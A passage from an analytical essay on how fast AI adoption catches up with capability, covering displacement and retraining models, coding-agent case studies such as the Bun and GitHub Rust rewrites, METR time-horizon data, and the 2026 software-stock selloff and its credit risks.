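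That is a small gain, and its size depends heavily on the details of the model. Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper had put it at about 4 percent. But even Levy Yeyati's slow path gets halfway in about seven years, less than half the time that routine automation took. Beraja and Zorzi also found larger gains from slowing automation when wages diverged faster than they had in the data. Their model has no retraining queue, and Levy Yeyati's has no borrowing limits. A longer queue would mean more months without pay, so the two problems would probably make each other worse.

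### Prepare or slow down?

Expanding retraining capacity avoids delaying the benefits of automation. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling that capacity cuts the welfare threshold from 7.2 to 3.4 percent, and cuts the cost that one more displaced worker at the peak imposes on others from $95,000 to about $23,000. According to the February version, the capacity does the most good if governments build it before the peak. Firms could also retrain their own displaced staff, who would then never join the queue, but they would have to retrain 70 percent of them to bring the fast path's peak down to the slow path's. Governments could also pay people more while they retrain, which would make staying more attractive and ease the borrowing problem.

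Beraja and Zorzi calculate that giving workers whose jobs are automated the same benefit through wage supplements alone would cost about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total. In 2022 the US Congress budgeted $551 million for a similar programme for workers displaced by trade.

The other option is to slow adoption through taxes, liability rules or the timing of government purchases. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) find that a temporary tax of 7.5 to 10 percent on automating routine jobs would have been right between 1985 and 1995, but they find no benefit from slowing progress in the technology itself. A small tax mainly deters automation that is barely profitable, so society loses little, whereas slower progress also makes the most valuable uses worse. By this reasoning, a tax on replacing clerks makes more sense than delaying the release of better models.

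Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) show in *Immiserizing Automation* that automating junior jobs can reduce long-run output, because fewer people then enter careers that reward experience. But in their model the transition is Pareto efficient, meaning that no policy, not even a well-designed tax, could help anyone without hurting someone else.

Delaying adoption also delays learning about AI's harms. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* argues that if regulators discover these harms mainly by seeing AI in use, faster adoption is generally better, especially if it can be reversed. This argument is weaker for job losses, which are hard to reverse.

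Slowing adoption at the peak is also hard to time. The peak comes when adoption is half complete, and nobody knows where AI adoption will level off.

A slowdown can build up an overhang. Suppose a government holds adoption to the slow path when firms would otherwise follow the fast one. After 4.4 years, firms have done 29 percent of the eventual automation instead of 90 percent. If a court then strikes down the restriction and adoption continues at the fast speed, displacement peaks less than a year later at 8.75 percent of the workforce a year, the same peak as without the delay. If better models have by then raised the final share of automated labour from 35 to 45 percent, the peak is over 11 percent. A temporary slowdown therefore helps only if the government uses the time to expand retraining, or lifts the restriction gradually enough that firms don't all rush to catch up.

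## Coding agents, 2025 to 2026

Software development is the occupation most likely to be already on a path as steep as Levy Yeyati's four-year one. In early 2025, most programmers who used AI asked a chatbot for a piece of code or accepted suggestions as they typed. By mid-2026, one engineer could use agents to rewrite a half-million-line program in under two weeks. Whether this change came from previously unused capability depends on how much the models improved over the same period.

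### From suggestions to agents

Suppose customers of an online shop can't log in if their password contains an accented letter. A programmer using a chatbot finds the code that handles passwords, pastes it into the chat, copies the suggested fix back and runs the tests. If a test fails, she pastes in the error message and asks again.

A coding agent works in the repository, the folder that holds a project's code. It searches for the relevant file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass. The programmer describes the fault and checks the result.

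Self-correction matters most on long tasks. If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it finishes without a mistake only 12 percent of the time. If tests reveal every mistake and the model gets a second try at each step, it gets 99 percent of steps right and finishes 82 percent of tasks. Real tests miss some mistakes, so the true gain is smaller, but the ability to run tests can still turn an agent that is useless for long tasks into one worth paying for.

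### How fast developers switched

Coding agents came into general use in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in May, and GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, launched its Copilot coding agent the same month. Microsoft soon began trying the Copilot agent on the core of .NET, a set of programming tools with millions of lines of closely scrutinised code.

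Revenue suggests that adoption rose sharply in the winter of 2025 to 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Code was earning $1 billion a year by November 2025 and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. Revenue is a poor measure of adoption, though, because it also rises when existing customers use the product more or when customers switch from a competitor.

Surveys come closer to providing the data needed to calculate a 10–90 time. In Stack Overflow's mid-2025 survey of developers, 14 percent said they used AI agents at work every day. If half did so by November 2026, and nearly all eventually will, the logistic curve through those two points has a 10–90 time of about 3.4 years. If 80 percent did so by then, it is about two years. The November 2026 shares are assumptions, but either time would be shorter than the 4.3 years that Iowa's farmers took to switch to hybrid corn.

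Running totals of agents' work can mislead. Amplifying (2026) counted 1.9 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) opened by Copilot's coding agent up to June 2026. But it found none from that agent in a September sample of 1,999 recent public pull requests. Developers may have moved to other tools, or the agent's work may no longer carry a recognisable label.

### From one hour to 27

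METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

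Success falls gradually as tasks get longer. In METR's method, the chance that a model completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour and completed 80 percent of tasks that took people about 15 minutes, which makes b roughly 1. On that curve, it would finish a four-hour task one time in five.

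Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If b is still about 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would finish a three-hour task nine times in ten.

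The 27 hours is how long a person would need, and an agent may finish much sooner. The agent fails half of such tasks, so an employer who gives it three days' work still needs someone to check the result.

The exact horizons are uncertain. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The test had few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long people would take on them. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. Her January prediction was close to November's figure, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

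The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

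AI models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI models, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

### Bun: 535,000 lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release computer memory themselves. Bun's developers kept making mistakes with this, which caused crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that moving Bun's 535,496 lines to Rust would have taken three engineers about a year. They could not have improved anything else in the meantime, so Sumner would never have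 done it.

In May 2026 he tried it with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, tested the method on three files, and then used it on all 1,448. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated each file, and two others, which saw only the new code, looked for reasons it was wrong.

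The first attempt went wrong within minutes because copies of Claude ran commands that wiped out one another's work. Sumner banned those commands and continued. For most of the 11 days, he watched the output, and when he found a mistake, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on Zig. The first full run failed in 972 test files. Two days later, 23 files still failed, and Sumner accepted the new code once all the tests passed.

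The model use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Three engineers would have cost $750,000 for a year, assuming $250,000 each. The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which have since been fixed. One of the new bugs involved a line of code that looked the same in both languages. The line ran in Zig's release build but was left out of Rust's, along with a necessary step it contained.

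Writing the code was much faster than releasing it. Claude Code began using the new Bun in mid-June, but the version for everyone else was still in public testing in July, eight weeks after the port was finished. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner had early access to the model and a commercial reason to make it look good.

The overhang argument also depends on models staying available, but access could be cut off. When Gergely asked Sumner about the project in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Fable was briefly out of service because the US government had imposed export controls.

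### GitHub: one piece at a time

GitHub's rewrite was more cautious. GitHub wanted to move the Copilot runtime, the software that runs its coding agents, from TypeScript to Rust so that the runtime would start faster and fit inside other programs. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how agents wrote most of the new version, which has more than 800,000 lines.

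Unlike Sumner, who had replaced everything at once, Toub replaced one component at a time while the rest of the team kept adding features. The job took 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with people reviewing the work, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub shipped 135 releases during that time.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Toub put the cost at about $120,000 for the models plus three weeks of his own time. He thought the same work would once have taken a team a year or two. At $250,000 per engineer per year, a team of five would have cost $1.25 million to $2.5 million, or roughly 9 to 19 times as much as the models and his time combined. This comparison slightly overstates the savings, because teammates also built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the work, according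 to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026).

Both projects were translations, which suit agents unusually well. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so a machine can check the new one against it. Engineer's Codex notes that designing a new product is harder, because nobody can test automatically whether a feature should exist. Many older programs also depend on things that nobody wrote down. Osmani (2026) warns in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that an unsupervised agent may produce code that appears to work but conflicts with what other teams rely on.

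### Better tools or better models?

If most of the gain came from better tools around existing models, those models had a lot of unused capability in 2024. If it came from new models, developers were mostly adopting new capability soon after it arrived. Researchers can test which is true by changing either the tool or the model and keeping the other the same.

In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo in two ways on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software. The model fixed 1.3 percent of the faults when it was given the files that seemed relevant and one chance to answer. The same model fixed 12.5 percent when it had a tool that let it search, edit and run code.

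The SWE-bench team later tested many models on SWE-bench Verified, which GitHub describes as a selection of 500 tasks that people have checked. The models ran in a deliberately simple agent that offers little more than a command line.

| Model | Tool | Benchmark | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None; one answer from selected files | SWE-bench | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-agent | SWE-bench | 12.5% |
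| GPT-4o | Simple agent | SWE-bench Verified | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Simple agent | SWE-bench Verified | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Simple agent | SWE-bench Verified | 74% |

A better tool multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score almost tenfold, so there was unused capability in 2024. But few firms would pay for an agent that fixes one fault in eight, especially if someone has to check the other seven attempts. Most of the climb to a useful level came from new models in an unchanged tool. (Some of it may be memory, since newer models could have seen the published fixes in training.)

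In February 2026, METR compared two commercial tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with its own simpler agents running the same models. Neither product clearly lengthened the models' time horizon.

Large projects may depend more on tools than benchmark tasks do. Sumner credits both the new model and a Claude Code feature that kept the 64 copies running. He says that without the feature he would have had to write his own, which suggests that an expert could have made up for the missing tool but not for a weaker model. He didn't repeat the port with an older model, so his judgement is untested.

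A smaller project supports the same conclusion. In February 2026, an engineer used AI to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular system for making websites, in about a week for $1,100. According to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, the project's makers considered four conditions necessary: Next.js had thorough documentation, it had a large test suite, there was a good foundation to build on, and the models had recently become good enough.

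Models and tools are also hard to separate completely, because AI companies now train models to use tools. A new model in a simple agent therefore benefits from its training with better agents. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a coding test without external tools.

On this evidence, coding agents are mainly an example of a short adoption lag. Developers started using new capabilities within months, and only a small part of the change came from capabilities that models already had but that needed a better tool to be used. The rewrites also fit the cost-threshold model described earlier, since Bun's developers were right to hold off in 2024, when a port would have taken a year, and to start once it took 11 days.

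### When AI made developers slower

In an early trial of AI's effect on productivity, experienced developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 developers do 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 percent.

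That gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own savings. But the trial used early-2025 models, and its participants knew their code so well that explaining a task to an AI could take longer than doing it, so the result is weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

METR started a second trial in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial now seemed to take 18 percent less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less time.

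METR considered these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part, or held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, because they didn't want to work without it. If AI halves the time for some tasks and makes no difference to others, and developers withhold most of the first kind, the trial will show almost no benefit. Their refusal also suggests that they had become attached to AI, even though it had slowed them down a year earlier.

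Agents speed up a developer's whole job by less than they speed up coding, because coding is only part of the job. If writing code takes 40 percent of her week and agents make it five times faster, she finishes the same work in 68 percent of the time, which makes her about 1.5 times as productive.

The largest measured effect is at an AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

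### Fewer juniors, more code to review

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in their payroll data that by July 2025, US employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak, while employment of experienced developers held up much better.

Agents can't have caused most of that decline, because few developers used them before 2025. Chatbots may have contributed, along with higher interest rates and the over-hiring of 2021 and 2022. If agents reduce employment too, the effect should appear in data from 2026 onwards, but it will be hard to separate from the earlier decline.

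More efficient coding can also create work. Sumner's port would have taken three engineers a year, but nobody lost a job to it, because the alternative was to leave Bun as it was. Engineer's Codex argues that most software firms have a backlog of similar improvements that have suddenly become worth making. Demand for software could rise for years, as demand for telephone operators did in the 1920s, but firms may need fewer junior programmers to meet it.

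The new bottleneck is code review. Suppose five developers each make four changes a week, and each change takes an hour to review, for a total of 20 hours. If agents triple the number of changes, review will take 60 hours a week, or 12 hours per developer. Unless review gets faster too, it will use up much of the time that the agents saved.

Some teams have responded by reviewing less. Amplifying examined a sample of 120 pull requests by Copilot's agent that projects accepted in August 2026. The typical one took about 75 minutes to merge if a person had reviewed it and 12 minutes if nobody had. Fewer than a third changed any test files. Many of the unreviewed changes may have been trivial.

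Standards for reviewing code have shifted quickly. In December 2025, Nicholson's *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* described people as remaining accountable for every line that ships. Less than a year later, according to Jovanović, no human had read all of GitHub's 800,000 new lines. GitHub's engineers were still accountable for the code, but they relied on tests and on reviewing the parts they considered risky.

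### Which occupations are like software?

Several features of software made fast adoption easier. A computer can check much of the work, and nearly everything an agent needs is already in digital form. Developers can build or adapt their own tools, and in most countries they need no licence. Mistakes are easy to undo before release because programmers work on copies and keep every earlier version.

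Other occupations share some of these features, but few share all of them:

| Work | Can a machine check it? | Are the inputs digital? | Can users build their own tools? | Is it free of licensing rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Data analysis | Calculations yes, conclusions no | Yes | Often | Mostly |
| Bookkeeping | Partly; accounts must balance | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
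| Insurance claims | Partly, against past decisions | Mostly | Rarely | Partly |
| Legal drafting | Very little | Mostly | Rarely | No |
| Medical diagnosis | Only later, from test results or how the patient fares | Partly | Rarely | No |

Data analysis is the most similar to coding, so adoption there is most likely to be as fast. Agents could also spread quickly through bookkeeping if software companies built the connections that bookkeepers can't build themselves. In law and medicine, a professional would still have to check and sign much of the work even if models improved as quickly as they have at coding.

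An insurer could build something like Bun's test suite for its claims department by running an agent on 10,000 old claims and comparing the agent's decisions with the clerks' decisions. Where they differed, a senior clerk would have to decide which was right, since clerks make mistakes too. The comparison would also miss whatever the clerks knew but never recorded, such as which repair garages tend to inflate their bills.

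## Financial markets: repricing before adoption

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases and software, lost about a sixth of its stock market value on 3 February 2026 because of an AI product released the previous Friday. Hardly any law firms could have switched to it by then. Investors sold because they now expected AI to take business from the company sooner, or were more certain that it would. Share prices depend on profits expected many years ahead, so they can change within a day if investors start to believe that the adoption lag is shrinking.

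### How an expected lag affects a share price

Suppose investors expect a software company to make the same profit every year until AI agents replace its product, and nothing afterwards. The company is worth

V = P × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

where P is the yearly profit, T the number of years until replacement and r the yearly return that investors require. If r is 8 percent and T is 20 years, the company is worth about ten years' profit. If investors cut T to 11 years, it is worth 7.3 years' profit. Its shares fall by 27 percent, although it hasn't lost a single customer.

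AI agents threaten software companies in two main ways. Customers might use coding agents to build their own software, or they might need fewer subscriptions, since many software companies charge for each employee who uses the product. An insurer that pays $100 a month in software fees for each of thirty claims clerks spends $36,000 a year. If agents let it manage with fifteen clerks, the bill halves, even if it keeps the same software.

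### The falls of February 2026

Thomson Reuters' shares fell in response to a set of plug-ins for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The plug-ins automated tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic's Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares* reports that the legal plug-in reviewed contracts, sorted non-disclosure agreements and checked compliance. *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* lists two later Anthropic announcements that also moved shares that month.

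| Date | News | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Cowork plug-ins | On 3 February, LegalZoom fell nearly 20%, Thomson Reuters about 16% and RELX, a British rival, 14% |
| 20 February | Claude Code Security, which finds and repairs weaknesses in software | Shares in security software companies fell |
| 22 February | Citrini Research's essay about a crisis in 2028 | On 23 February, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points |
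| 24 February | Plug-ins that work with products from Salesforce, Intuit, Docusign and others | Software shares regained part of their losses |

Investors once expected some of these companies to benefit from AI, according to Semafor's *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (2026). Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* described Thomson Reuters's software for automating legal work as more threatened than its database. An agent still needs an accurate record of court decisions, but it may not need a separate program for reviewing contracts. The shares had already lost nearly half their value in the previous 52 weeks, so the plug-ins only sped up an existing decline.

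Citrini, a little-known research firm, wrote its essay with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. The essay announced no new product, and its opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, companies replace white-collar workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies with falling sales buy more AI. Unemployment passes 10 percent, and the S&P 500 index of large US companies falls 38 percent from its peak. The damage then spreads to private lenders and mortgages, as Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) summarises.

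The essay had more than 22 million views on X by the time FXStreet published *Citrini's AI doom report sees software, payment stocks tumble* (2026). DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, called it the primary reason for that Monday's fall, while Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described it as a partial cause. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. If the essay moved prices, it did so by changing what investors imagined, since it reported nothing new about what AI could do or who was using it.

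### Where the shares stand in late 2026

The S&P 500 software and services index fell by more than 26 percent between late January and its April low, according to Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*. By 6 October it had recovered completely and was up 5 percent on the year. Meanwhile, analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8 to 20.6 percent. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, said the collapse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some people on Wall Street had expected.

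Investors misjudged whether AI would help or hurt security software companies. By October 2026, shares of CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had all at least doubled in price since the start of the year, because companies were spending heavily on protection. An analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) said that investors used to see such companies as threatened by AI but now saw them as necessary for adopting it.

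Other companies did worse. Thomson Reuters' Canadian shares were still down about 15 percent on the year in mid-November, according to its own news agency, Reuters (2026). Its third-quarter revenue had grown by 10 percent, but its profit had dropped from $423 million to $339 million (The Canadian Press, *Thomson Reuters reports Q3 profit down from year ago*, 2026). In February, investors had worried that AI would make the company's products cheap to replace, but now they worried about how much it was spending on AI.

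RELX's underlying revenue grew by 7 percent in the first nine months of the year (dpa-AFX, *RELX PLC 9-month Underlying Revenue Rises; Confirms FY26 Outlook*, 2026). In mid-November it was buying back its shares at about 3,000 pence (RELX, *Transaction in Own Shares*), compared with roughly 4,000 pence in early 2025. Shares in Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, were down nearly 28 percent on the year in December (Jadeja, *Salesforce Beat Earnings but Is Down 10% and Nearly 28% This Year*, 2026). Their latest fall followed a strong quarter and a disappointing forecast.

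February's fears may still prove correct. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres might make AI coding a bigger threat to software companies.

### DeepSeek and the price of chips

Share prices can also fall on news that should speed up adoption. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value, a one-day record.

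Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. But demand for chips is the number of uses multiplied by the computing power each use needs. If each use needs a third as much computing power, Nvidia sells fewer chips only if the number of uses grows less than threefold. By July 2025 Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, up from about $3.5 trillion before its value fell.

Cheaper models also make more tasks worth automating. The DeepSeek news was therefore a possible trigger for a catch-up in adoption, even though Nvidia's share price fell.

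### From share prices to loans

A fall in share prices hurts shareholders, but it becomes a wider problem if borrowers can't repay their debts. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) examines this danger in a stress test of rapid AI adoption. Private credit funds, which lend to companies without going through a bank, managed more than $2.5 trillion worldwide by 2024. They have lent a meaningful share of that money to finance purchases of software and technology companies at prices that assumed continued growth.

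Suppose a fund has lent $600 million to a software company worth $1 billion, and the loan is due next year. Shares in similar companies then fall 26 percent, so lenders value this one at $740 million. If they still lend at most 60 percent of a company's value, it can borrow only $444 million, and it will default unless its owners provide the other $156 million. The company could fail because investors expected rapid AI adoption, even if its customers never left.

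Such losses might stay hidden for a while, because private credit funds typically report the value of their loans 60 to 90 days late and rely on models instead of market prices. US life insurers held an estimated $600 billion to $800 billion of private credit and similar assets by 2024. Chen stresses that private credit was fragile before AI, and that higher interest rates could cause the same trouble. AI adds a shock that could hit many borrowers at once.

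Households are another route. Banks lend to well-paid office workers on the assumption that they will stay well paid, and the US mortgage market is worth about $13 trillion. In Chen's formula, a borrower defaults when her income drops below her debt payments, and the chance of this in a year is

Φ(−ln(Y/D) / σ)

where Y is her income, D her debt payments, σ the volatility of her income (20 percent) and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Chen's example has Y/D at 1.5, which means that debt payments take two thirds of her income. That is very high for a borrower with good credit. The results are much milder if payments take 40 percent:

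| Permanent loss of income | Chance of default, payments take two thirds | Chance of default, payments take 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | 6.7% | Under 0.01% |
| 20% | 18% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 92% | 13% |

The formula leaves out food and other living costs, so the last column is too optimistic. Still, a modest pay cut would probably not cause mass defaults among typical borrowers, though long unemployment could. Any damage might also stay local. House prices fell 40 percent in Detroit when its car industry collapsed in the 2000s and 30 percent in Houston after the 1980s energy bust, but neither decline caused a national crisis.

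### Chen's spiral

Chen also models the loop at the centre of the Citrini scenario, in which displacement lowers demand and weak demand leads to more automation. A simpler version shows when such a loop dies out. Suppose firms cut wages by W, workers reduce their spending by a share c of what they lose, and firms cut a further b dollars of wages for each dollar of lost sales. The total cut is

W / (1 − cb)

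If c is 0.85 and b is 0.4, an initial cut of $100 million grows to about $152 million and stops. The spiral continues without limit only if cb reaches 1, which would require firms to cut about $1.18 of wages for every dollar of lost sales.

In Chen's fuller model, new work can offset the displacement, and there are three possible outcomes. If new work appears faster than AI removes old work, labour's share of national income doesn't fall. If AI removes work faster, but its capability growth stays below a certain threshold, labour's share settles at a lower level. Above that threshold, labour's share falls towards zero unless the government intervenes.

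Chen simulates capability growth of 5, 20 and 40 percent a year. At 20 percent, consumer spending falls by 5 to 12 percent over ten years, compared with 5 percent in the 2007–09 recession. At 40 percent, it falls by 15 to 30 percent. Chen also runs the model 2,000 times with randomly chosen settings. The typical run is harmless, but about 14 percent produce a demand shortfall of more than 30 percent. That figure depends on which settings Chen allowed, so it isn't the probability of a crisis.

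The model has serious weaknesses. Chen presents growth of 40 percent a year as an example of the explosive outcome, but the paper's own formula and settings give a threshold of at least 44 percent. The proof is also inconsistent, because its stability condition implies that a stronger response to falling demand makes the economy more stable. Firms in the model automate more only when demand is lower than they expected, so firms that expected the fall would not add to the spiral.

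Several settings in the model make a crisis more likely. Owners of capital spend only 15 cents of each extra dollar, although the studies Chen cites suggest 30 to 40. Adoption has a κ of 2, so it goes from 10 to 90 percent in 2.2 years, about half the time hybrid corn took in Iowa. The growth rates of 20 and 40 percent have no clear unit. METR's time horizons grow about tenfold a year, but nobody knows how to convert that into a rate at which AI replaces labour.

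Chen's wage data offer little support so far. Pay grew more slowly in AI-exposed occupations between 2019 and 2023, but it had also done so between 2015 and 2019, and the additional slowdown was not statistically significant.

### New work, cheaper goods and policy

Critics of the Citrini scenario think it leaves out how economies adjust. The trading firm Citadel Securities said it ignores macroeconomic fundamentals (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Chen takes the main objections seriously and builds some of them into the model.

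The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have found that new kinds of work roughly offset automation in the past. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add a total of only 0.7 to 1.6 percent to output over a decade. But new work may come too late if AI spreads within a few years and displaced workers need longer to retrain.

AI could also make goods cheaper, so that lower pay buys as much as before. This helps people less if they have debts. Suppose a clerk's monthly pay falls by 10 percent, from $6,000 to $5,400, and her mortgage payment stays at $2,000. She has $3,400 left instead of $4,000, so everything else she buys would have to get 15 percent cheaper to leave her as well off. Housing and healthcare, where AI may reduce costs more slowly, take up much of a typical budget.

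Governments could support spending directly. In Chen's simulation with 20 percent growth, transfers worth a tenth of national output keep labour's share above 40 percent if they start within six months. Smaller transfers after a two-year delay don't prevent a severe fall. Chen estimates that new transfer programmes take one to three years to set up, while existing unemployment insurance starts paying almost immediately.

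### Official warnings about fast and slow adoption

Central banks can lower interest rates within weeks, but this may not help much if people are out of work because of AI. Chen cites a 2026 speech by Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, in support. Lower rates can keep credit flowing and prevent a financial panic, but they don't bring back work that AI has taken over.

Officials have also warned about the opposite risk, that adoption will be too slow to repay what investors have spent on AI. In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the valuations of AI-focused technology companies were particularly stretched, and warned that as these companies borrowed more, lenders would share the losses. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund listed disappointment about AI among the main risks to global growth, but said faster adoption could raise it.

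Some private forecasters plan for both. *Fog of war*, by the asset manager Aberdeen Investments, includes one scenario called "AI and capex collapse", in which investment in AI falls sharply, and another called "AI eats all the jobs".

An investor who owns both software and chip companies has some protection, since fast adoption may hurt one and help the other. The protection fails if AI becomes efficient enough to replace software products without needing many more chips. It also fails if software companies spend heavily on AI that their customers don't want, because then both software companies and chipmakers sell less than they expected.

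### When many firms use similar agents

Banks and investment funds may also adopt AI agents. If many use the same model, they could misjudge the same loans or sell the same shares at once. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 about this risk and about dependence on a few AI suppliers.

Suppose N lenders each estimate the risk of a loan, with a typical error of σ and a correlation of ρ between their errors. The typical error of their average estimate is

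σ × √[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N]

If 100 lenders make uncorrelated errors, the errors mostly cancel out, and the average estimate is off by 0.1σ. If the lenders use similar models and the correlation ρ is 0.5, the average is off by 0.71σ, about seven times as much.

Ordinary trading programs have already produced such effects quickly. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and mostly recovered within about half an hour, as automated traders sold to one another or withdrew.

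Experiments with AI traders give mixed results. Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) had language models play a trading game designed to test whether people copy one another. The models followed the crowd less than human professionals had and relied more on their own information, but they could still be led to follow the crowd when told to maximise profit. In simulated markets, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that trading programs learned, without communicating, to avoid competing with one another. Neither experiment shows what would happen if hundreds of firms gave similar agents real money during a panic.

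### What share prices reveal about an overhang

The 26 percent fall in software shares could reflect very different beliefs. Investors may have expected AI to replace the products in about 11 years instead of 20, or seen a one-in-four chance that the companies would soon be worthless. Or they may have expected profits to grow by 2.6 percent a year instead of 4 percent, which would be disappointing but hardly a sudden release of unused capability.

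Share prices also reflect only what investors expect listed companies to earn. If agents made insurance claims much cheaper to process, competition might force insurers to pass the saving on to customers. Adoption could then be rapid and valuable without raising insurers' share prices. A fall in software share prices doesn't show that the capability already exists, because investors may be selling in expectation of better models rather than wider use of today's.

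Customers' behaviour is better evidence of adoption. Chen suggests watching net revenue retention, which compares what last year's customers pay a software company this year with what they paid last year. If it stays above 110 percent and software companies still charge per employee, Chen would count that as evidence against the predicted collapse in software revenue. If an insurer halved both its claims staff and its subscriptions, the software company's retention rate for that customer would be 50 percent. If many customers did the same, the drop would show in software companies' accounts within a year or so.

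## Military drones and AI hacking tools: adoption under rivalry

A firm or an army may buy a new technology before it is worth the price because it expects that a rival will otherwise buy first. It may also hold off for years because it knows the rival would immediately match any purchase, and then both may buy at the same time. Rivalry could therefore plausibly trigger a sudden catch-up, especially in war and computer security, where falling behind can be disastrous.

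### To race or to wait

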